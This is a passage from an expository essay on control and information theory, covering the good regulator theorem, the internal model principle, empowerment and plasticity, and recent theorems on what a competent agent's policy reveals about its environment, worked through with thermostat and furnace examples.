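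For example, suppose a bird remembers which of four trees has fruit (2 bits) and which of eight colours the sky was at sunset (3 bits). If its memory of the trees were scrambled, it would usually go to the wrong one and might starve, but scrambling its memory of the sky wouldn't affect its survival. So only 2 of its 5 bits are semantic information. If the trees stood in two pairs and the bird could see the fruit from either tree in the pair, it would need only 1 bit.

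The method gives two numbers, the amount of semantic information and its value, which is how much the scrambling reduces the system's chances. A small amount of information can have a large value, as with the password. The value can also be negative, when the information leads the system to do the wrong thing and it would do better acting at random.

Survival is a narrow test, however. An astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy would have no value unless it affected their survival. We could substitute another goal, such as keeping a house warm, but the answer would then depend on the goal. For example, knowing gas prices is essential for staying warm on a tight budget but useless if the budget is unlimited.

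The answer also depends on how long we wait. Flint describes a ship that sinks after its crew has charted an unknown coast but before anybody uses the map. The map never helps anyone survive or achieve anything else, so it would score zero on a test based on its effects. Yet it seems wrong to say the crew knew nothing about the coast.

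## Can a system be controlled without being known, or known without being controlled?

Both are possible. A simple rule can hold a room at 20°C without any record of how cold it is outside or how strong the furnace is, and a thermometer can track the temperature of a room it cannot heat. Two well-known results, the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, seem to show that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. But "model" has a different meaning in each, and what each result shows depends on that meaning.

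### Control with little knowledge

Suppose a room's temperature is

y = g·u + d,

where u is the furnace setting, g is how many degrees each unit of the setting adds, and d is the temperature the room would have with the furnace off. At each step, a controller reads the temperature and changes the setting:

u(t+1) = u(t) + k × (target − y(t)).

Engineers call this an integral controller, because the setting is a running total of past errors. If the error is e, the rule raises the setting by k·e, which warms the room by gk·e. The next error is therefore

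e(t+1) = (1 − gk)·e(t).

The disturbance d cancels because it is the same at both steps. The error shrinks if 1 − gk is between −1 and 1, so gk must be between 0 and 2.

For example, let g = 1, k = 0.5 and d = −10, with a target of 20 and the furnace initially off.

| Step | Setting | Temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 26.25 | 16.25 | 3.75 |
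| 4 | 28.13 | 18.13 | 1.88 |

After ten steps the error is about 0.03 degrees, and the setting is almost 30. If the weather then warms by 5 degrees, the room overshoots to 25 and the error starts halving again.

The designer needed to know only that the furnace warms the room and that g is less than 4. The controller doesn't compute g or d. A final setting of 30 fits g = 1 and d = −10, but it also fits g = 2 and d = −40, since 1 × 30 − 10 and 2 × 30 − 40 both equal 20.

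The controller's actions still carry information about the disturbance, as the Touchette–Lloyd theorem requires, because for a given furnace each value of d leads to a different final setting. The controller gets this information from the room as it runs, so nobody has to supply it in advance.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their theorem applies when the outcome depends only on the system's state and the regulator's action, and they call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome.

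Suppose cold and mild nights are equally likely, and a furnace can run on high or low. High on a cold night and low on a mild night both give 20°C, while high on a mild night gives 30°C. One regulator always sets the furnace to high on cold nights but sets it by coin toss on mild ones. The room is at 20°C three quarters of the time and at 30°C otherwise, so the temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

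Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy. The regulator can therefore improve by choosing low more often on mild nights, until it always does so and the entropy is zero. The same argument applies to any regulator that can produce different outcomes from the same state, so an optimal regulator must produce a single outcome for each state.

The regulator could still vary its actions if they lead to the same outcome, for example by tossing a coin to choose between a gas furnace and an equally powerful electric one. Conant and Ashby regard this variation as unnecessary complexity. Their theorem proves only that a regulator without it takes exactly one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state.

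The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", overstates their result. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider all of these unnecessarily complex. Imran Thobani adds in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that a regulator without randomness is not always simpler to build, since removing noise can take extra work.

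The word "model" is a bigger problem, because the theorem counts any function of the state as a model, even a constant. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter stuck at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but the putter doesn't model the hole in any useful sense.

Conant and Ashby also assume that the regulator can respond to the state directly, without having to infer it. Their conclusion that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment therefore relies on a much richer idea of a model than the one in their proof.

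### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the original claim "simply false" if modeling a system means reconstructing its variables or structure from information about them. He then gives conditions under which a regulator must store something that deserves to be called a model.

In his version, the regulator receives only a clue about the state. The best action then depends only on how likely the clue makes each possible state. But a regulator could choose that action from a table that lists one for each clue, without calculating any probabilities. Acting as if it had a model therefore doesn't show that it has one.

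Wentworth therefore adds a second stage. The regulator sees the clue, stores a note about it, and only later learns which task it faces.

Suppose the clue is a weather forecast that puts the chance of rain at 10, 30, 80 or 90 per cent. If the only task is to decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worthwhile when rain is more likely than not, a note of "yes" or "no" is enough. But if the task might instead be to decide on a bet that is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 20 per cent, or on one that is worth taking only when it is above 85 per cent, the note must distinguish all four forecasts. It can still omit whether the forecast came from the radio or a newspaper, because that would not affect any decision.

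The result needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it.
- Storage is costly, so the note contains as little information as possible.
- The tasks are varied enough that, whenever two clues imply different probabilities, at least one task requires the regulator to act differently.

The note must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the clue, however the regulator encodes them. The note is a model in a substantial sense, because it contains everything the clue revealed about the system. But the argument doesn't apply to the integral controller, which has a single task and acts on each reading as soon as it arrives.

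### The thermostat objection

Richard Kennaway has objected that the good regulator theorem doesn't apply to thermostats. In the theorem, the system's state affects the regulator, and the two together determine the outcome. A thermostat measures the outcome, which is the temperature of the room, rather than the weather. That temperature depends partly on what the thermostat did earlier, so there is a loop, and the theorem doesn't include loops. Kennaway extends the objection to every controller that senses the variable it controls.

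Conant and Ashby distinguished error-controlled regulation, which acts only after something has gone wrong, from cause-controlled regulation, which responds directly to the disturbance. In their example, if a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby considered error control inferior because it can never remove all the variation in the outcome.

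That is true if the disturbances keep changing unpredictably. But if the disturbance is constant, the integral controller's error shrinks toward zero, even though the controller responds only to errors.

Conant and Ashby thought their theorem covered both kinds of regulation. But their proof allows the regulator a separate action for each state of the system, while a thermostat detects a disturbance only through its effects on the room. So Kennaway's objection to the proof seems right. Even so, the integral controller satisfies the theorem's conclusion once its error is zero, because its setting is then 20 − d (with g = 1), a function of the disturbance.

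### The internal model principle

Control theorists, including Francis and Wonham in a 1976 paper, developed a more detailed result for controllers with feedback. It is usually stated as the claim that such a controller must contain a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, says every word of that statement needs a footnote.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that uses only sets and functions. It divides the world into the controller, the thing it controls, and an outside source of disturbances and targets. There are four assumptions, and the integral controller meets all of them when the disturbance is constant:

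- Internal stability. Everything eventually depends only on the outside source. Here, d determines the final temperature and setting.
- Perfect regulation. The error goes to zero.
- Error feedback. Only errors affect the controller from outside. When the error is zero, the setting stays where it is.
- Detectability. The controller's states over time reveal the state of the outside source. Here, each d leads to a different setting.

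The conclusion is that, when regulation is perfect, the controller's dynamics copy those of the outside source, with a different controller state for each state of the source. A constant disturbance follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t). Once the error is zero, the controller follows the rule u(t+1) = u(t), with a setting of 30 when d is −10 and 25 when d is −5. In this sense, the integrator is a model of constant disturbances. Wonham's own example is a target that jumps to a new value and stays there, but the mathematics is the same because the error depends only on the difference between the target and d.

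The principle also helps explain when this controller fails. Suppose the weather gets colder by one degree per step. The error then follows

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + 1,

which settles at 2, so the room stays two degrees too cold for as long as the cooling continues. A rule that leaves the setting alone when there is no error copies a constant, but it does not copy a steady fall. Engineers can fix this by adding a second running total, which settles at the rate at which the furnace setting has to rise.

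Perfect regulation does not by itself require a model. A furnace permanently set to 30 keeps the room at exactly 20°C without a thermometer while d is −10, but it fails as soon as d changes. In his second result, Wonham therefore requires regulation to stay perfect when the system's parameters change. He argues that the controller must then have both error feedback and an internal model.

### Springs and rocks that count as models

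Thobani argues that this definition of a model is still too broad. His first counterexample is the suspension spring on a bicycle. The terrain is the outside source, the spring is the controller, and regulation counts as perfect whenever the ground is level. The spring has a different length for each height of the terrain. If the bumps die away in a regular pattern, the spring meets Wonham's assumptions and counts as an internal model of the terrain. But the spring responds only to the ground pushing on it from under the wheel, so nobody could use it to find out what the ground will be like further along.

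We could rule out the spring by requiring that the outside source not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani's second counterexample, a rock on a beach, meets this requirement. Suppose high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock gives off radiation in a pattern that changes reliably over time, so it contains a clock.

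We can now sort the rock's states into two groups. If the first wave arrived at time 0, one group contains "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time", and the other contains the rest. The rock is in the first group exactly when the current wave is high, so by Wonham's definition it contains a model of the waves. But we chose the groups using what we already knew about the waves, so the useful model is in our heads.

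Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions about the target system that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. He suggests that the model may also need to be able to run for a while without input, but thinks that requiring complete independence would be too strict.

The integral controller does better on these tests than the spring or the rock. Its stored setting guides its behaviour by determining how much heat the room gets. If a fault made the thermometer always report zero error, the room would stay at 20°C for as long as the weather held. So the setting works as a prediction that the room will need as much heat at the next step as it does now. But this model is very limited, and can't predict what would happen if somebody opened a window.

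### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these assumptions by defining a model differently. A controller has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about the environment, even if the controller doesn't resemble that environment. The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, including systems with loops and agents that see only part of their environment.

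Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 19 or below, "warm" at 21 or above, and "fine" in between. The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold", switches it off after "warm", and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting with the heater on at 19, the system repeats four combinations:

on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20.

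Virgo and colleagues call such a collection a regulating set. Every combination in it is acceptable (here, between 19 and 21), and the system never leaves it.

An observer can use this set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20, so the observer attributes the belief "19 or 20" to the thermostat, and when the heater is off, the belief is "20 or 21".

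These beliefs also change correctly. Someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 and left the heater on would expect 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then read "warm", they would conclude that the room was at 21. When the thermostat switches off, its attributed belief becomes "20 or 21", which is less precise but still true. The definition allows this loss of detail as a kind of forgetting.

According to the theorem, a controller keeps a system within acceptable states, from a suitable starting point, if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to the controller that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. Every good regulator, including the thermostat in Kennaway's objection, therefore has a model in this sense.

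However, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of its acceptable positions, but that belief never changes. A detective whose beliefs change with each clue is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues say it would be useful to separate the trivial parts of an interpretation from the rest, but they don't attempt it.

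Mutual information gives a rough idea of the difference. Over the thermostat's cycle, the temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing whether the heater is on reduces this to 1 bit, so the thermostat's state carries half a bit of information about the room's temperature, while the doorstop carries none because it has only one state.

Virgo and colleagues also emphasise that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the controller. The observer chooses the boundary and the goal, as with reference frames for agency, but also chooses the regulating set. Different regulating sets can lead to different beliefs.

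| Result | What counts as a model | Does the integral controller have one? | A trivial case that also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The action is a function of the system's state | Yes, once the error has gone | A putter stuck at one angle |
| Wentworth | A stored note is equivalent to the probabilities of the states | The argument doesn't apply | None, unless the clue reveals nothing |
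| Wonham | The controller's dynamics copy those of the outside source | Yes, for constant disturbances | A rock on a beach |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs that the goal is met | Yes | A doorstop |

Only Wentworth's result, which needs the strongest conditions, requires the controller to store what it has learned about the system's state in a form it can use for many purposes. The other three results are compatible with a controller that contains very little knowledge.

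### Moving without seeing, and seeing without moving

It is easier to find a system that is known but not controlled than the reverse. An astronomer can know a planet's orbit precisely without being able to change it. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the terms control theory uses for these two properties. A system is controllable if actions can take it from any state to any other. It is observable if the sensor readings over time, together with the actions, determine its starting state.

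Suppose a house has a heater in the attic and a thermometer in the living room, and no heat passes between them. Let x₁ and x₂ be how many degrees the attic and living room are above the outdoor temperature. Each loses half of its extra warmth per step:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t)

y(t) = x₂(t).

Kalman's tests count the independent directions in which actions can move the state and the independent directions that the readings reveal. One unit of heat changes the state by (1, 0) at first and (0.5, 0) a step later. These point in the same direction, so the controllability rank is 1. The current reading weights the state by (0, 1) and the next one by (0, 0.5). These are also parallel, so the observability rank is 1.

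The heater affects only the attic and the thermometer measures only the living room, so the thermometer doesn't register what the heater does. The two ranks don't show this. If we move the thermometer to the attic, feedback control becomes possible, but both ranks are still 1. The rank of the product of the two test matrices does change, from 0 with the thermometer in the living room to 1 with it in the attic. This rank counts the directions in which actions can change what the sensor reads.

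The attic can still be controlled when the product is zero. A constant setting of 10 eventually brings the attic to 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, wherever it starts, because the gap from that final temperature halves at each step. But whoever chooses the setting needs to know how fast the attic cools. If they thought it kept 60 per cent of its extra warmth per step instead of 50, they would choose a setting of 8 when aiming for the same 20 degrees, and the attic would end up only 16 degrees warmer than outdoors.

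The attic controller has no sensor, but makes up for this with knowledge of the dynamics. The integral controller lacks that knowledge and relies on its sensor instead. In the living room, an observer can know both the temperature and the dynamics exactly and still have no control.

### Empowerment

A rank says nothing about strength, since a heater that can warm the attic by only a thousandth of a degree has the same rank as a powerful one. A measure called empowerment combines controllability and observability into one number that can also reflect strength. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest amount of information an agent could send through its actions to its own later sensor readings:

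empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Here A is an action or sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. Empowerment measures how much difference the agent's choices could make to what it senses. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure of success that would apply to any animal or machine. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person.

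*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that if every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a large square grid senses its own position. At each step it can stay still or move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place.

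| Starting cell | Readings after 1 step | Empowerment | Readings after 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The agent has more empowerment at the centre, because two of its moves in the corner run into walls. But the ranking of places can depend on how far ahead we look. From the centre of a closed 3-by-3 room, the agent can also reach five readings after one step, but never more than nine. From a cell on a narrow bridge, it can reach only three after one step, but hundreds later if the bridge leads to an open field. A single empowerment score therefore needs a time horizon.

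In the house with its heater in the attic and its thermometer in the living room, empowerment is zero over any horizon. The heater doesn't affect the probabilities of the thermometer's readings, so the readings contain no information about the heater's actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the general linear case, in which the channel is the effect of the actions on the state multiplied by the sensor's weights. That product is zero in this house, but if we count the whole state as the sensor reading, both the product and empowerment are nonzero.

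When the thermometer is in the attic, empowerment also depends on the heater's strength. If the thermometer adds normally distributed noise and the variance of the heater's setting can be at most 15 times the variance of that noise, one-step empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. With a weaker heater, whose setting can have at most three times the noise variance, it is 1 bit. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) contrasts empowerment with control theory in the same way, since controllability and observability count whole dimensions.

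Klyubin and colleagues intended empowerment to exclude control that the agent can't perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment. That makes sense as a measure of options from the agent's point of view. But the heater does warm the attic, so a system that scores zero can still affect the world.

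Useless influence can also raise empowerment. An animal in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce flashes of light and see them, whether or not they help it survive.

Empowerment also depends on what we assume the agent knows. Suppose the sensor on the ten-switch safe reports only "open" or "closed". Empowerment calculated for one particular combination is 1 bit, because some action opens the safe and others leave it closed. If the combination is random and the agent doesn't know it, every action has the same 1-in-1,024 chance of opening the safe, so the outcome carries no information about the action and empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues point out that knowing more about the state of the world can increase empowerment in this way.

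### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a matching quantity, plasticity, for how much an agent's observations can affect what it does. A blind controller, such as a furnace on a timer, has zero plasticity.

In an ongoing exchange, actions affect observations and observations affect actions, so ordinary mutual information can't tell the two directions apart. Abel and colleagues build on directed information, which separates them. At each step, it counts how much the actions so far reveal about the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

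I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Empowerment is the largest value of this quantity over a set of possible agents. Plasticity instead uses the flow from observations to later actions. Since one side's actions are the other side's observations, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues also generalise the measure to compare actions and observations from different periods, for example to track an agent's plasticity as it learns.

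They also prove that the two can conflict. For a given agent and environment, the two flows add up to the total mutual information between all the actions and all the observations. Suppose the agent and environment exchange one bit each way for ten rounds. The ten actions contain at most 10 bits, so the two flows can't add up to more than 10. If 8 bits flow from the agent to the environment, at most 2 can flow back.

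So we can't assume that a system's plasticity and empowerment can always both increase. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system counts as an agent if and only if both are above zero. They present this as speculation, and it depends on which alternatives we consider.

The integral controller shows why. Suppose d is equally likely to take any of eight values and then stays constant. The controller's first adjustment reveals which value it is, so 3 bits flow from its observations to its actions. No information flows the other way, because the controller follows a fixed rule without randomness. Anyone who has seen the earlier readings already knows its next action, so that action can't add information about the next reading. The controller would therefore have zero empowerment while holding the room at 20°C if we consider it as a single agent in a specific environment, the setting that *A Bellman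 Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), a follow-up, studies. It has positive empowerment only if we include other rules it might have followed, such as one with a different target temperature.

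## What must an agent know to succeed at one task, and at many?

An agent can be perfect at one task while its behaviour reveals very little about how its environment works, but an agent that is only moderately good at a wide range of tasks may have to reveal almost everything. Several theorems published since 2025 quantify this difference. For a fixed setting, they describe how much an agent's policy reveals about the dynamics, meaning what each action leads to.

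In the theorems, an environment has a finite list of states, a finite list of actions and a probability for each transition. For example, suppose a house is either cold or warm each hour, and an unlabelled heating switch can be up or down. Four probabilities describe the dynamics, one for each combination of current temperature and switch position. Each is the chance that the house will be warm an hour later.

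### One task

Suppose we know none of these probabilities, but somebody tells us that the best policy for keeping the house warm is to put the switch up when the house is cold and down when it is warm. We learn that "up" is more likely than "down" to warm a cold house, and that "down" is more likely to keep a warm house warm. Each fact had a 50 per cent chance of being true, so together they give us 2 bits. But we still don't know the probabilities. In a cold house, "up" might work 90 per cent of the time and "down" 10 per cent, or "up" might work 51 per cent of the time and "down" 50 per cent.

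Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove a general formula. If an environment has n states and m actions, the mutual information between the environment and its optimal policy is

I = n log m.

With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 100 × log₂ 4 = 200 bits. The dynamics have 400 × 99 = 39,600 free parameters, because each of the 400 state-action pairs has 100 outcome probabilities that must add up to 1. The policy therefore provides about one bit for every 200 parameters, and no finite number of bits could specify even one parameter exactly.

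The formula assumes a uniform prior, under which every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely before we see the policy. The proof relies on a symmetry between actions:

1. A policy here assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ policies.
2. Take any two of them. In every state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. The second policy now does in the altered environment exactly what the first did in the original. So if the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it.
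3. Swapping is reversible and only rearranges the probabilities. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.
4. Environments in which two policies tie for best take up no volume, much as a line takes up no area. Almost every environment therefore has exactly one optimal policy.
5. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities to one of mⁿ equal parts, which gives log mⁿ = n log m.

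The result is the same for any reward that depends only on the state and varies between states. It also doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent looks. A task that requires planning a thousand steps ahead gives 200 bits, and so does a single-step task, provided the agent might start in any state.

The policy can't reveal more than n log m bits about the environment, because writing down one of m actions for each of n states takes at most that many bits. These bits are informative because the policy is optimal. A table filled in at random also takes 200 bits to write down, but it contains no information about the environment.

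The figure is best read as an upper limit. Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but people rarely have such priors. Somebody who sees the word "on" beside a heating switch already expects "on when cold" to be the best policy, so they learn little from hearing it confirmed. The uniform prior also gives zero probability to two actions having exactly the same effect, although most buttons in a house don't affect its temperature. The theorem covers only optimal policies that ignore the past and don't randomise, but near-optimal policies of this kind have the same number of entries, so the limit applies to them too.

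### Many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue the goals they are given. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

Their definition of a competent agent has two numbers, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, a bounded goal-conditioned agent must satisfy

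chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance of success.

For example, suppose a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or alert an engineer. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the maintenance robot must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The definition makes no assumptions about how the agent reasons, and doesn't require the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the state and doesn't randomise, that the dynamics stay the same, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

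An observer extracts a transition probability by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a furnace has an igniter that works with probability p on each try. The agent can press a red button to bet that the furnace will light on at most k of its next ten tries, or a green button to bet that it will light on more than k. The agent can't switch after its first press. The table shows the better bet when p is 30 per cent.

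| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

An optimal agent changes from green to red at k = 3. An observer who sees only this change can work out that p is between about 26 and 36 per cent. More tries would narrow the range, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every transition.

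If the agent sometimes fails, it may change sides slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the observer's estimate is still at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each try adds two sub-goals (returning to the igniter and getting the required result), and the first button press adds one more, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. For a transition that has a 50 per cent chance of happening and an agent with δ = 0, the error in the estimate is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Less competent agents give equally accurate estimates if they can handle deeper goals.

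| Failure rate δ | Depth that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 when p = 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 501 |

The agent in the last row may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving each goal, but its policy must still reveal the dynamics as accurately as an optimal agent's does at depth 51.

The bound is less useful for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 per cent, the maximum error at depth 51 is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability. So the theorem doesn't require the agent to know about a gas leak that happens on one ignition in a hundred.

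We can use the house with the unlabelled switch to compare the two theorems. An optimal policy for one task gives 2 bits of information. Bets with ten tries place each of the four probabilities in one of 11 ranges, which gives about 3.4 bits per probability under the uniform prior, or nearly 14 bits in total. Each time we double the number of tries, an optimal agent reveals roughly one more bit about each probability, and this continues without limit.

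The definition requires competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only the bets. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 transitions. With 25 tries per bet and 25 useful values of k for each transition, the proof still needs about a million bets. A search that repeatedly halves the range of k would need only about five bets per transition. Richens and colleagues hope to use such methods to check the plans of AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but they say this will need algorithms that scale better.

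### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the bets in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the mean error for some of the combinations they tested.

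| Steps of training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least trained agents, which had tried each action in each state only about five times. Goals beyond depth 200 made no difference even with the best trained agents. The remaining error therefore probably came from what the agents had not learned rather than from the extraction method.

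Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The method still worked, which suggests that doing well on average may be enough.

But all the agents made their choices by planning with an explicit model, which they had learned from their random walks. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would also contain a model.

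### Goals for the next step only

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for agents that optimize only the result of their next action. Even if a policy is optimal for all such goals, every transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Any action is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so the policy doesn't narrow the range of possible transition probabilities.

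This is compatible with the formula n log m, which also covers one-step tasks, because Harwood and colleagues measure how much our beliefs change on average, while Richens and colleagues ask for a limit on the error that holds in every environment. Suppose we start with a uniform prior in the house with the unlabelled switch. Learning that "up" is the better choice in the cold raises our estimate of its chance of working from 1/2 to 2/3, but "up" might still work only 1 per cent of the time if "down" works even less often.

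Adding more goals of this kind may not help. An agent that looks one step ahead and can make the house warm or cold on request needs only the same two comparisons as before, because the switch position more likely to warm the house is less likely to leave it cold. Its policy for both goals together still gives 2 bits. The igniter bets give more information because they compare p with a series of fixed benchmarks, while the one-step goals only compare one action with another.

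### Agents that toss coins

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that if δ is less than 1/2, the extraction still works on an agent that randomises and so might be able to hide its ignorance. The guarantee is weaker, however. With 25 tries and p = 50 per cent, the maximum error for an optimal agent rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

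The limit of 1/2 matters because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its side of each bet wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. It therefore meets the standard for δ = 1/2 on these bets, even though its choices carry no information about p. The result for an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success holds only if the agent cannot toss coins.

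Cifuentes also finds that much simpler bets are enough. The observer can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes over many tries. If p is 30 per cent, one success (30 per cent) is less likely than three failures in a row (34 per cent) but more likely than four (24 per cent). These two choices place p between about 28 and 32 per cent, a narrower range than the ten-try bets gave.

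The theorems discussed so far require success on every goal, or at least every bet. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret. Regret here is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. If one side of a bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, an agent with a regret of 0.02 can choose the worse side at most 3 per cent of the time. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, it can choose the worse side about half the time with the same regret. We can therefore infer more about what an agent knows from low regret on easy bets than from low regret on close ones.

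In one version of the resulting bound, the mean error in the observer's estimates after N tries is at most

1.73/√N + 1.5 × average regret,

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. More tries reduce the first part but not the second, because an agent can have low regret on average while being permanently wrong about a few transitions.

Nayebi points out that even exact transition probabilities don't, in general, settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose "up" and "down" each warm the house half the time, and "up" fails one night. The probabilities don't determine whether "down" would have worked that night. Success at these goals therefore doesn't require the agent to know the answers to such questions.

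### Agents that can't see the state

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. Surprisingly, an agent that can't see or feel anything in the house with the unreliable igniter can still carry out its side of the bet by acting at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually try the igniter as often as it needs to. It needs knowledge only for the first press, which chooses the side.

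So a competent blind agent must have information about p that it could not have gathered in that house. It could also achieve its goal without knowing it had, because the goals refer to the true state, not to what the agent observes. Cifuentes acknowledges both oddities. If the goals referred only to observations, the blind agent would need no knowledge of the house. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

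Nayebi avoids this problem by asking what an agent must predict about its own future observations. The agent bets on whether an event will happen if it takes a given series of actions. An ordinary bet shows only whether the agent should consider the event more or less likely than not. Someone who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely makes the same bet as someone who thinks it is 90 per cent likely. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which optimal agents make the same choice on every such bet.

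The solution is to offer a choice between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers rain to a 55 per cent lottery but not to a 65 per cent one gives away its estimate. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the observer's estimate is at most

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

For an agent with no regret and ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. With a single lottery, the error could be as large as 0.5, so the observer learns little more than whether the probability is above or below 50 per cent.

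Similar bets force an agent to remember things, as Wentworth's two-stage tasks do. Suppose a guard sees somebody lock a door on some days and unlock it on others. The door looks the same afterwards, but the guard should make opposite bets about whether it will open. A guard who can't remember which happened has to bet the same way in both cases, and will be wrong in one. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret can't have such gaps in memory when the bets are one-sided enough and common enough.

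Nayebi also suggests that agents facing changing circumstances need lasting internal variables similar to emotions. But the theorem behind this suggestion requires only that an agent's memory differ between two circumstances that call for opposite bets. A note in memory reading "locked" would meet that requirement.

### Does the agent have a model, or does the observer?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can act on what it senses without building an internal representation. But the agent may not use the model that an observer extracts from its policy.

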